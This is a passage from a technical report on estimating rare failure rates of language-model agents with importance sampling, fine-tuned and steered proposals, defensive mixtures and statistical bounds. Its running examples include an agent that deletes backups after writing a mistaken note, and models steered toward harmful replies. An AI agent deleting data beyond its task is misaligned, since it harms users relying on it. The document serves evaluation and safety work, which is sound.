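### Why the penalty uses reverse KL

With no penalty, the copy would settle on whichever way of failing is easiest to learn. This would increase χ², which measures the mismatch between the target's failures and the copy's. χ² is hard to penalise directly because a batch of samples gives a poor estimate of it.

The lopsided proposal described earlier, which deletes files by shell command in 19.9% of runs and by script in 0.1%, has a χ² of about 49. Nearly all of that value comes from the script deletions, but 88% of batches of 128 runs contain none. From such a batch, even a tester who knew the target's exact proportions would compute a χ² of 0.25.

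The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the proposal's own failures, of the log of how overrepresented each failure is. For the lopsided proposal it is 0.66, and a batch with only shell deletions gives 0.69. The problem shows up in the batch because the overrepresented shell deletions are common there. Like χ², reverse KL is zero only when the two distributions of failures agree. Its weakness is that it barely increases when the proposal loses a route completely. If the proposal never deleted files by script, reverse KL would still be only 0.69, while χ² would be infinite. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty cannot recover a route that the surrogate neglects.

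Failures are too scarce early in training to measure any divergence among them, so Yang and colleagues apply the penalty to every sequence, harmless or not. At each position they compare the two models' probabilities for every token u in the vocabulary, instead of only the token that was sampled:

R(y) = Σ over positions ℓ, Σ over tokens u, of q(u | text before ℓ) × log [ q(u | text before ℓ) / p(u | text before ℓ) ]

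This penalty, averaged over the copy's sequences, equals the reverse KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole sequences. It therefore also penalises the copy for failing more often. Raising the failure rate from 10⁻⁶ to 0.2 adds at least 2.3 to the average penalty, and raising it from 10⁻⁹ to 0.2 adds at least 3.6, even if the copy otherwise behaves exactly like the target.

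Yang and colleagues also tried other penalties:

- When they computed the penalty on the target's sequences instead of the copy's, it failed to stop the copy concentrating on a few routes, because the target almost never fails.
- When they applied it only to failing sequences, it had no effect in the early steps, and the results got worse.
- A per-token version of χ² produced weights that spanned many more orders of magnitude.
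- Swapping the two models' roles in the per-token KL, while still sampling from the copy, made little difference. The pooled estimates were 0.94 and 0.98 times the reference value.

This suggests that drawing the sequences from the copy matters more than the direction of the KL divergence, although the last result comes from a single type of event.

### Adjusting the strength of the penalty

A λ that is too small lets the copy settle on a few sequences, which makes the estimate too low. One that is too large keeps failures rare. The right value depends on the event, the length of the text and the stage of training, so the method adjusts λ after every step:

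new λ = λ × exp( 0.01 × (target share − observed share) )

While fewer than 10% of the batch fails, the method aims for an effective share, as defined earlier, of 0.5% over the whole batch. After that, it aims for an effective share of 10% among the failures.

With these settings, λ can only fall in the first phase, because the effective share of 128 samples is at least 1/128, or 0.8%, which is above the target of 0.5%. The penalty starts strong, at λ = 10, and weakens until failures become common. In the second phase it can strengthen again, but by no more than 0.1% per step. Yang and colleagues treat the effective share only as rough feedback, because it can't reveal a missed route.

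### Measuring error in orders of magnitude

Researchers usually judge an estimator by its mean squared relative error, but this gives misleading comparisons for rare events. An estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801 to the sum of squared relative errors, while an estimate that is too low can never add more than 1. An estimator that is nearly always far too low can therefore look good. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the event with the worst estimates, a token of probability about 10⁻¹⁰, showed the largest improvement by this measure.

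They use the quantile log error instead, which is the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(estimate / true rate)| over many repeated estimates. The log error of a single estimate is 1 if it is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and infinite if the estimate is zero. A quantile log error of 1 therefore means that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is a much looser target than the 10% relative error in the earlier examples. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 3/μ runs to reach it, just enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

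### Results on short texts

Yang and colleagues tested 319 combinations of model, text length and event. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion, and the texts were 10, 30 or 50 tokens long. In 246 combinations, the event was that a single token appeared. In 63, it was that a simple classifier rated the text as profane, and in ten, that three tokens appeared in the same text. The single-token events had probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹.

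For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token GPT-2 texts, the fine-tuned copy needed 1,103 samples to get within a factor of ten, while naive Monte Carlo needed 9.24 × 10⁷. In 10-token Gemma-2 texts, the copy needed 1,445 samples and naive Monte Carlo needed 1.35 × 10⁸. Each figure is a geometric mean over ten events. With 128 samples per estimate, the average quantile log error for the 60 rarest GPT-2 events was 1.17, so 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15. The copy needed fewer samples than naive Monte Carlo for 230 of the 235 single-token events in the efficiency comparison.

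To test whether changing the weights was worthwhile, the researchers used the same surrogate and penalty to train two simpler proposals: the steering vector mentioned earlier and a set of fixed amounts added to the output scores. Both lost more of their advantage than the fine-tuned model did as the required accuracy increased. The researchers left out Angell and colleagues' tuned steering because it needs examples of the event to build and tune the proposal, so it remains unclear how it compares with fine-tuning on events common enough for both methods.

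The averages also don't show how much the events varied at 50 tokens, the longest length. Training took 1,067 seconds and each sample 0.0254 seconds, so 1,103 samples should bring the total to about 1,100 seconds. The reported average is 2,235 seconds, which is possible only if at least one of the ten events needed 46,000 samples or more. By the same calculation, no event at 30 tokens needed more than a few thousand. Three lengths are too few to establish a trend, but such a large sample requirement at 50 tokens is a bad sign for agents that write thousands of tokens.

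The surrogate in these tests was also unusually good. The event was the appearance of a token, and the surrogate was that token's log-probability. Yang and colleagues chose informative surrogates to test the training procedure on its own. They haven't shown that the procedure works when the surrogate is only loosely related to the failure.

### When the training cost pays off

Training one copy took as much computing time as generating about 46,000 ordinary GPT-2 texts or 54,000 Gemma-2 texts. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 3/μ runs to estimate μ within a factor of ten, so it takes less computing time than training when the event is more common than about 6 × 10⁻⁵. For a 10% error, it needs about 100/μ runs, so training could save computing time for events as common as 2 × 10⁻³, if the copy's importance weights are even enough to reach that accuracy.

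For much rarer single-token events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, total computing time fell by factors of 1,750, 1,660 and 949 for texts of 10, 30 and 50 tokens. The table shows some of the events that required three words in a 10-token GPT-2 text. The last column divides the computing time of naive Monte Carlo by that of the trained copy, including training, so a value below 1 means naive Monte Carlo was faster.

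| Words required | Probability | Naive samples | Samples from the copy | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and (in this order) | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| the, was, village (in this order) | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect (in this order) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
| the, was, and (any order) | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 0.007 |
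| the, was, village (any order) | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,162 | 640 | 0.56 |
| the, was, connect (any order) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

For the most common events, training made the estimate about 60 to 150 times less efficient. For events in which the words could appear in any order, training improved efficiency by at most a factor of 11. Three words can appear in six orders, and the copy has to produce all six in roughly the target's proportions. An agent can usually reach the same failure in many more than six ways.

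The profanity events show the same effect. At the strictest threshold, for 10-token GPT-2 texts, the copy needed 64 samples, compared with 34,858 for naive Monte Carlo. But training the copy takes as much computing as generating 46,000 texts, so naive Monte Carlo still used less computing overall.

### Comparison with a Markov-chain sampler

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes a way to reach rare texts without training a proposal. Its Markov chain, outlined earlier, samples from a tilted version of the model's distribution, in which each text's probability is multiplied by

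exp(−λ × φ(y))

where φ is a score for the text and λ here sets the direction and strength of the tilt. The researchers run chains at several strengths and combine the results with ordinary samples. Their statistical method, MBAR, estimates the unknown scaling constants of all the tilted distributions together and so recovers the original probabilities.

They tested it on a model with a few million parameters trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. With about the same number of generated tokens, their estimates reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could, with much narrower confidence intervals in the tails. Doubling the length of the chains still changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly 100%. The samples also showed an unexpected failure, in which the model repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of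 times. Readability changes gradually from text to text, so the chain can move toward hard-to-read text in small steps. The researchers say that when an event is almost always absent, the method needs a proxy that varies smoothly.

Yang and colleagues gave the sampler their own single-token surrogate as the proxy and compared the two methods on five tokens in 10-token GPT-2 texts. They allowed the sampler 1.38 times the computing time needed to train a copy and draw 128 samples from it.

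| True probability | Copy: share of samples with the token | Copy: estimate | Markov chain: share with the token | Markov chain: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 17% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.007% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 35% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 26% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

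The Markov chain did about as well as the copy on the two more common tokens but never produced the other three. The usual convergence checks can pass in such cases because chains that all miss the event still give similar results.

The sampler could have been given a stronger test. Yang and colleagues used the same ten tilt strengths for every event, with no tuning. The surrogate also rewards texts after which the token is likely, not the token itself. Even for the most common event, the tilt made the token only 1.7 times as frequent. A stronger tilt or a different score might reach rarer events. Still, the result shows that a score can work well for training a copy but be of little use for guiding a Markov chain.

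### A possible surrogate for an agent that deletes data

Yang and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that a surrogate for a complicated failure could target a step the failure requires. Their example is an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A differentiable score for the whole sequence is hard to write, but training can raise the probability of the delete command's tokens. Some of the copy's runs will then issue the command without the permissions, and these count as harmless under the event definition.

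The shell agent that must not delete backups shows what this might involve. The tester first lists the commands that could delete them, such as direct deletion, a file search with a delete option, a synchronisation that removes extra files, and a short script. At the start of each tool call, the tester asks how likely the copy is to write any command on the list:

S = (1/T) × Σₜ log [ Σ_d q(d | xₜ) ]

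Here T is the number of tool calls, xₜ is everything in the prompt and response before the command in call t, and d runs over the listed commands. Each q(d | xₜ) is a product of token probabilities, so computing it takes one extra pass through the copy.

Because the sum is inside the logarithm, the score depends only on the total probability of the listed commands, and the penalty determines how that total is divided among them. Reverse KL is smallest when the copy divides the total in the same proportions as the target, as an importance-sampling proposal should. Averaging the logarithms of the separate probabilities, as Yang and colleagues do for words in any order, would instead push the copy toward using every command equally often.

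The necessary condition also has to be rare. If the copy always meets the condition but otherwise behaves like the target, its failure rate is μ divided by how often the target meets the condition. Suppose the target deletes the backups once in a million runs but deletes some file, usually a temporary one, in 5% of runs. A surrogate for deleting any file can raise the copy's failure rate to only about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the list contains only commands that name the backup directory, and the target attempts these once in 100,000 runs, the copy's failure rate can reach 10%. The shorter list may leave out a command that deletes the backups without naming them, such as one that clears the parent directory.

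A surrogate based only on the command would also miss failures that depend on what the agent wrote earlier. Iterative Unalignment treats the sampled text as fixed when it changes the weights, so the surrogate makes the command more likely after text the copy has already written but doesn't reward the copy for writing text that leads to the command. In the earlier example, nearly all the target's deletions followed a mistaken note at the third call that the directory held temporary files. Training on the command alone would teach the copy to delete the directory without writing the note first. The tester would have to add a term for the note to the surrogate, which requires already knowing that the note leads to deletions.

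Long runs would also make training expensive. At the assumed ten cents a run, generating 38,400 training runs costs $3,840, not counting the cost of updating the weights and restoring the environment each time. That is much less than the $300,000 naive Monte Carlo would cost to measure a one-in-a-million failure to within a factor of ten, but the resulting proposal covers only one task and one kind of failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* suggests fine-tuning a single proposal for many prompts to spread the cost.

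Since a LoRA change is separate from the original weights, the tester could apply it only during the risky tool call, much like the short steering window described earlier. Training could then start from snapshots saved just before that call, so each training run would generate only a few dozen tokens. These runs would be closer in length to the 10-to-50-token texts that Yang and colleagues tested, but the copy would never learn to produce failures that begin before the snapshot. The snapshots would have to come from ordinary runs of the target, in the proportions in which those runs reach the call. Otherwise the estimate would describe only the situations the tester happened to save.

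## Actions the target would never take, and failures the proposal never finds

If the proposal fails in ways that the target never would, those runs get weights close to zero, and the tester loses only the time spent on them. It is more serious if the target can fail in ways that the proposal almost never does, because the estimate then comes out too low in most tests and far too high in a few.

### Failures with almost no weight

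The prompted agent that kept mentioning its extra instruction was an example. It failed in 300 of 1,000 runs, and 240 of those failures had weights near zero. The estimate was still right but less precise, because the other 60 failures, equally weighted, give a relative standard error of 12.5%, instead of the 4.8% that 300 would give.

These runs can still mislead people who read the transcripts. A developer who opens a few of the 300 failures at random will mostly see an agent following an instruction that the target never receives, and may try to fix a problem the target doesn't have. Sorting the failures by weight puts the ones that matter for the target first.

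A weight near zero applies only to one exact sequence of tokens, so the target may still fail in the same way through other sequences. For example, the target would almost never mention the proposal's instruction before deleting backups, but it may delete the same backups quite often after a remark about disk space. Wasting some runs on failures that mention the instruction is harmless, but if 299 of the proposal's 300 failures do so, the proposal rarely samples the failures that the target would produce.

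### Exact zeros and tiny probabilities

A language model's final step, the softmax, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. The inference engine can then set some of these probabilities to exactly zero. Top-p sampling does this to the least likely tokens. Constrained decoding, which many agents use for tool calls, does it to every token that would break a required format, such as a fixed list of tool names.

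If the target gives any token in a sampled run probability zero, the run's weight is zero, as it should be. For example, a proposal without the format constraint might call a tool that isn't on the target's list, which the deployed agent could not do. The scoring code has to keep that token's log-probability of minus infinity. Skipping the token would treat its ratio as one and count a failure the deployed agent could not produce.

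If the proposal gives zero probability to an action the target can take, the estimate misses failures that require that action. Suppose the target samples without top-p and takes a risky option with probability 0.001. Steering raises this to 0.04 and leaves 0.96 for the safe option. If the proposal runs with top-p at 0.95, only the safe option is kept, so the steered agent never takes the risky one. Format constraints can have the same effect. If the target writes tool calls freely, it may produce a malformed command that the scaffold runs anyway, but a constrained proposal can't write that command.

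Angell and colleagues require the proposal to be able to write everything that the target can write. The estimate needs this only for failing trajectories, but the broader requirement is easier to check. Running the proposal without top-p meets the requirement, but is very inefficient for long runs if the target uses top-p. Suppose the target's top-p rule removes 1% of the probability at a typical step. Even a proposal identical to the target apart from that rule would stay within the target's allowed tokens for 5,000 steps with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²², so practically every run would have weight zero.

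One remedy is to run both models at each step, find the tokens that the target's rule keeps, and sample from the steered model's probabilities for those tokens only, rescaled to sum to one. Both models can then write the same texts. The tester should run both in a single engine, because a rounding difference can add or remove a token at the edge of the kept set and wrongly give a real failure a weight of zero.

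For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimate a harmful-reply rate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. The zero most likely means that none of the steered model's replies counted as harmful, which doesn't rule out a harmful reply. For a reworded version of the request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is 0.14.

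The Phi-4 figure is the total weight of the harmful replies divided by the number of replies. If it came from 500 replies, as the estimates in the rewording experiment did, the weights add up to only 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. A numerical error of 0.01 per token, all in one direction over a 300-token reply, would change the figure by a factor of 20. Missing a kind of harmful reply that the steered model hardly ever writes could cause a larger error. If the target writes such a reply once in a billion attempts, the true rate is about 200 times the estimate.

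Nobody can check the figure by counting, because even a count accurate to within a factor of ten would take about 6 × 10¹¹ ordinary replies. The plot that compares estimates with direct counts can't be used to check it either, because Angell and colleagues raised every value below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ before plotting.

The estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² is most safely read as the combined probability of the kinds of harmful reply that the steered model wrote. To treat it as the target's total rate of harmful replies, a tester needs evidence that the other kinds are rarer still, such as similar estimates from differently built proposals. Even then, it applies only to one exact wording of the question. The estimate for the most harmful rewording on Phi-4 is 1.5 × 10⁻³, so if more than one in 300 million people asked the question that way, they would receive most of the harmful replies.

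### Two routes to the same failure

Suppose the target fails by route A once in 100,000 runs and by route B nine times in 100,000, so its failure rate μ is 10⁻⁴. The tester's proposal takes route A in 30% of runs and route B once in a million. This can happen if the proposal learned from examples of A and steering made the choices that lead to B less likely.

Suppose the target can fail in two ways, A with probability 10⁻⁵ and B with probability 9 × 10⁻⁵, and the steered copy fails by A with probability 0.3 and by B with probability 10⁻⁶. A failure by A then has weight 10⁻⁵ / 0.3, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, and a failure by B has weight 9 × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁶ = 90. A test of 1,000 runs produces about 300 failures by A and, 999 times out of 1,000, none by B. The tester then estimates a failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 5%, although the true rate is 10⁻⁴. The effective sample size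 among the failures doesn't reveal the underestimate, because the observed failures all have equal weights and it therefore equals their number.

In the remaining test, a single B failure adds 90 / 1,000 to the estimate, raising it to 0.09, or 900 times the true rate. The average over all 1,000 tests is 10⁻⁴, as expected from an unbiased estimator. Reaching a 10% error would take about 81 million runs of this proposal, compared with one million runs of the target itself.

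Reichherzer and colleagues' estimates were too low in the two insecure-code cases where their proposal produced none of the target's failing programs. No statistic computed from the 300 A failures could have revealed B.

If the B failure does appear, the tester should keep it, even if it looks like an outlier. Removing it would put the estimate back at 10⁻⁵. A weight above one means that the target is more likely to produce that exact run than the copy steered to fail, so the copy undersamples some of the target's behaviour. The tester should read the transcript, build a second proposal that takes the same route often, and keep the results from both proposals.

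### Drawing some whole runs from the target

A defensive mixture caps the weights. Before each run, the tester chooses the target with probability α and the proposal otherwise, and the chosen model generates the whole trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is then αp(τ) + (1 − α)q(τ), whichever model wrote it, and the weight is

w_def(τ) = p(τ) / [ αp(τ) + (1 − α)q(τ) ] = 1 / [ α + (1 − α)/w(τ) ]

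Here w(τ) is the ordinary weight p(τ)/q(τ). Because the denominator is at least αp(τ), no weight exceeds 1/α. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) uses this bound to show that the variance is finite for a bounded quantity such as a yes-or-no failure. The tester needs at most 1/α times as many runs as naive Monte Carlo.

With α = 0.1 in the two-route example, the mixture takes route B with probability 0.1 × 9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.9 × 10⁻⁶, or 9.9 × 10⁻⁶. The table compares 1,000 runs of each design.

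| Design | Weight of an A failure | Weight of a B failure | Chance of seeing B | Estimate if B appears once | Runs for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 90 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 81 million |
| 10% of runs from the target | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 | 1% | 0.009 | 8.2 million |
| Target only | 1 | 1 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 1 million |

The mixture makes the worst overestimate ten times smaller, but the estimate is still 10⁻⁵ in 99 tests out of 100. The relative error on route A rises only from 4.8% to 5.2%. A larger share of target runs lowers the cap on the weights, but as the share approaches one, the method becomes naive Monte Carlo and loses the advantage of a good proposal.

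*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses this tradeoff for a proposal learned from data. One term in its bounds is the learned proposal's error divided by the defensive share, and another grows with the share, so a poorly learned proposal needs a larger share. Because the analysis covers continuous quantities, not text, a tester can use it to decide which way to adjust the share, but not by how much.

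The cap does not solve the problem of long runs either. In the log-normal example with 10,000 tokens, the proposal's runs have defensive weights of practically zero and the target's runs have weights of almost exactly 10, so the estimate is what the tester would have got from the 100 target runs alone.

Mixing token by token, as Angell and colleagues do, caps only each token's ratio, so the limit for a run of L tokens is (1/α)^L, or 10⁴⁰ with a 10% target share and 40 tokens. This is because each token is in effect drawn from one of the two models at random, and the probability of drawing from the target 40 times in a row is only 0.1⁴⁰. Real weights stay far below this limit because the two models agree on most tokens. But if steering strongly suppresses three separate choices on the way to route B, the weight can approach 10³, whereas mixing whole trajectories caps it at 10. A tester can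 combine the two methods by drawing a tenth of the runs entirely from the target and the rest from the token-by-token mixture.

### A lower limit that needs no coverage

An importance-sampling estimate can't be negative, and its average over many repetitions is μ. If more than one estimate in 20 were at least 20 times μ, those estimates alone would pull the average above μ. This is a case of Markov's inequality:

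P( estimate ≥ c × μ ) ≤ 1/c

With c = 20, the chance that an estimate is at least 20 times too high is no more than 5%. An estimate of 10⁻⁴ therefore gives a lower limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ on the true rate at 95% confidence. For the Phi-4 figure, the lower limit is 2.5 × 10⁻¹³.

The limit holds for any run length and any number of runs, however uneven the weights are. It also holds if the proposal gives some of the target's failures probability zero, because the average estimate is then below μ. But it requires correct log-probabilities, a proposal fixed before the final runs, and a judge that doesn't count harmless runs as failures. A tester who makes five estimates and reports the largest has up to a 25% chance of being 20 times too high, but the limit still holds for the average of the five.

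Markov's inequality ignores how many runs went into the estimate, so the limit is usually very loose. The tester can do better by testing each candidate rate m separately. Let xᵢ be the weight of run i if it failed and 0 otherwise, choose a number b between 0 and 1 in advance, and multiply together over all runs

1 + b × (xᵢ/m − 1)

If the true rate is m or lower, this product averages at most one, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. The tester can reject every m for which the product reaches 20. For 300 A failures in 1,000 runs and b = 0.05, that rules out every rate up to about 8.8 × 10⁻⁶, whereas dividing the estimate by 20 rules out rates only up to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

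### Why there is no matching upper limit

A second target that never takes route B, but is otherwise the same as the target in the example, has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. In 999 tests out of 1,000, the proposal's runs and weights look the same for both targets. They would also look the same for a third target that took route B once in a hundred runs, as long as the proposal still took it once in a million. No calculation on those runs can give an upper limit on the failure rate that is right for all three targets.

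Runs of the target do give one. If the true rate is μ, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs is (1 − μ)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

μ ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the rule of three, the 95% limit used earlier for runs without a failure. When failures do occur, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which finds the rates that would make the observed count too surprising. Ten failures in 10,000 runs give an interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³.

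The table gives the 95% limits for the two-route example, where the true rate is 10⁻⁴. Each row shows the most common outcome of 1,000 runs.

| Runs | Typical result | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the target | no failures | none | 0.3% |
| 1,000 from the proposal | estimate of 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | none |
| 900 from the proposal, 100 from the target | estimate of 10⁻⁵ | about 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3% |

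The 3% in the last row comes from the 100 target runs alone. The proposal's runs can lower this limit only if the tester assumes coverage. Suppose no failure has a weight above W. By the rule of three, a kind of failure that never appears in 1,000 runs of the proposal has a probability of at most 0.3% under the proposal, and so at most 0.003 × W under the target. If W is 10⁻³, the limit is 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is useful. A 10% defensive mixture guarantees only that W is at most 10, which gives a limit of 3% again.

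This affects the first example in the report, where a developer used 400 proposal runs to decide that an agent deleted files in fewer than one in 5,000 runs. The calculation assumed that the proposal raised the probability of every way of deleting files by the same factor. Without that assumption, the developer would need about 15,000 runs of the target with no deletions to reach the same conclusion.

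### Bounds from other methods

Several other groups bound a model's failure rate instead of estimating it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies Clopper–Pearson intervals to the probability that a model answers a prompt harmfully. Its algorithm uses the model's internal activations to choose which beginnings of a reply to explore first, and it obtains lower bounds even when harmful replies are extremely rare.

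A beginning that often leads to harm can give a lower limit on the target's overall failure rate. Suppose the target starts a reply with a certain sentence with probability 10⁻⁵, which its token probabilities give exactly, and 40 of 50 of its continuations are harmful. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit for 40 out of 50 is about 0.68, so the overall rate is above 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. An agent's early steps also include tool outputs, whose probabilities the tester usually doesn't know. Those probabilities cancel in an importance weight but not in this calculation, so it works only if the environment always responds in the same way.

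*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) bounds the violation rate from above and below without random sampling. The method applies to rules that, once broken, stay broken whatever text follows, and it explores the tree of possible outputs token by token. The total probability of the violations found so far is a lower bound on the violation rate, and adding the probability of all unexplored text gives an upper bound. The upper bound is hard to lower for long outputs. If a text had just 20 points where two tokens were equally likely, there would be about a million versions to resolve, and an agent's run has far more such points.

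Transluce, a non-profit research lab, calls its version the propensity bound. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, it is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language. Transluce searches over inputs by training other models to write realistic prompts that bring out the behaviour, whereas the tester in this example keeps the task fixed.

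The proposal's runs also give a steadier lower bound on μ. A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so the proposal's failure rate times the geometric mean of its failures' weights is at most μ. In the two-route example, this bound is 10⁻⁵ when B is absent and 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ when B appears once, while the ordinary estimate jumps to 0.09. The bound is stable because it hardly changes when a neglected route appears, but for the same reason it can't help find that route. It is guaranteed only for the proposal's true averages, so a tester should still allow for sampling error.

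An upper bound on the failure rate can come from predicting how long a model lasts before it fails. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict a lower bound on the number of responses a model generates before the first unsafe one. They use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown. For a fixed prompt, a 95% chance of lasting 1,000 responses corresponds to a failure rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per response, and lasting longer at the same probability corresponds to a lower rate.

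### Pooling several proposals

The most direct way to look for routes to failure that a proposal misses is to build other proposals by different methods. One could steer the refusal direction, another could use a prompt that mentions time pressure, and a third could be fine-tuned on a different list of commands. Proposals that share training examples or a surrogate are likely to miss the same routes.

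Suppose the tester adds a second proposal that takes route B in 30% of runs and route A once in a million, and runs each proposal 500 times. If each proposal's runs are weighted separately, the first usually gives 10⁻⁵ and the second 9 × 10⁻⁵, each with a small stated error. The disagreement shows that at least one proposal is missing some failures. Averaging the two estimates gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the true rate.

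Pooled weights fix this. The tester treats all 1,000 runs as draws from one mixture and divides the target's probability by the mixture's:

w_pool(τ) = p(τ) / [ a₁q₁(τ) + a₂q₂(τ) + … ]

Here aⱼ is the share of runs from proposal j. In the example, each route has probability 0.15 under the mixture, so each A failure gets a weight of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ and each B failure gets 6 × 10⁻⁴. With about 150 of each, the estimate is 10⁻⁴ and its relative error is about 7%. *Improving Population Monte Carlo* (2016) proves that when each proposal contributes a fixed number of runs, pooled weights never give a higher variance than separate ones. Pooling requires the tester to score every run under every proposal, rebuilding the prompt each time if the proposals' prompts differ. The defensive mixture is the special case in which one of the pooled models is the target.

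Adding a poor proposal to the mixture does limited harm. If a good proposal supplies a quarter of the runs, the mixture gives every trajectory at least a quarter of the probability the good proposal gives it, so no weight is more than four times what it would be under the good proposal alone. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) proves that the variance also grows by at most a factor of one over the good proposal's share, for estimators that use the known averages of the weights to cancel some of the noise.

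Engineers who estimate how often complex systems fail have begun to train proposals to differ from one another. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains several components with a penalty that pushes them apart, then samples from their mixture. The method divides credit for each sample among the components in proportion to how likely each was to produce it, and samples more often from components that account for more of the total weight. A tester who did this with fine-tuned models should keep sampling from each one at some minimum rate, because a model earns no credit for a route to failure that hasn't appeared yet. No published work appears to have tried this method on a language model.

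### Scoring failures found by other means

A tester can also check coverage without waiting for the proposal to produce a failure, by using any failing transcripts from red-teaming sessions, incident reports, runs of earlier versions or ordinary runs of the target. For each transcript, the tester rebuilds the prompts, runs the target and every proposal over the stored response tokens, and computes the weight the transcript would have had if the proposal had generated it.

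A transcript of route B would have a weight of around 90, while the proposal's own failures typically have a weight of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The exact value depends partly on irrelevant wording, so it helps to check where in the transcript the large ratios occur. If they occur at the command that deletes the files, the proposal is avoiding that route. If the weight instead builds up gradually over the reasoning, the proposal may be writing in a different style, which is the long-run problem described earlier.

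Failures from the target's ordinary use are the most informative, because they appear in the target's own proportions. If 30 such failures, collected without regard to how they happened, all have small weights under the proposal, the rule of three applies to them too. At 95% confidence, less than about 10% of the target's failure probability lies in routes with large weights, so an accurate estimate of the rest would be at most about 10% too low. A company with incident reports could use this to set an upper limit on the failure probability, even with no record of how many comparable runs took place.

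The 30 failures must come from the same version of the agent doing the same task, which rules out most transcripts from earlier models. They must also be a fair sample, but a company's reports include only the failures that someone noticed. If an agent deletes a backup that nobody needs for months, the reports may not include that failure.

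## Estimating without token log-probabilities

Computing an importance weight requires the target model's probability for tokens that another model chose. Testers can always compute this probability for an open model they run themselves, but they usually can't get it for a model they reach through a company's interface. The newest closed models return less log-probability information than some older ones did.

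### What the providers return

As of 10 September 2026, *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's main interface, lists log-probabilities as an option for the text of the model's messages. A developer can get the log-probability of each token the model wrote and of the most likely alternatives. Computer-use calls, which record actions such as mouse clicks, have no such field, although an agent is more likely to do harm through an action than through a message. The option for retrieving reasoning tokens returns them encrypted.

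Most access to log-probabilities disappears when the model reasons before answering. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026, developers must remove all log-probability options from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept that setting, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept it, and so do the GPT-5.6 models, as OpenAI stated on 22 October. But if the deployed agent reasons, the same model with reasoning switched off is a different target with a different failure rate.

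Users have also found gaps in the log-probabilities the interface returns with reasoning off. In spring 2026 tests reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of each sampled token, but requests for two or more alternatives per token caused server errors on three of the four models. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. In January 2026 a user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the log-probabilities came back empty when the output had to follow a fixed JSON format. OpenAI may have fixed these problems since.

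Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists the log-probability field as "always empty", and a newer Chinese version, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, has the same entry. The evidence on Google is older and more limited. Jiri_Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through a similar interface, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that they weren't supported yet. The exchange doesn't cover Google's own interface or its current models.

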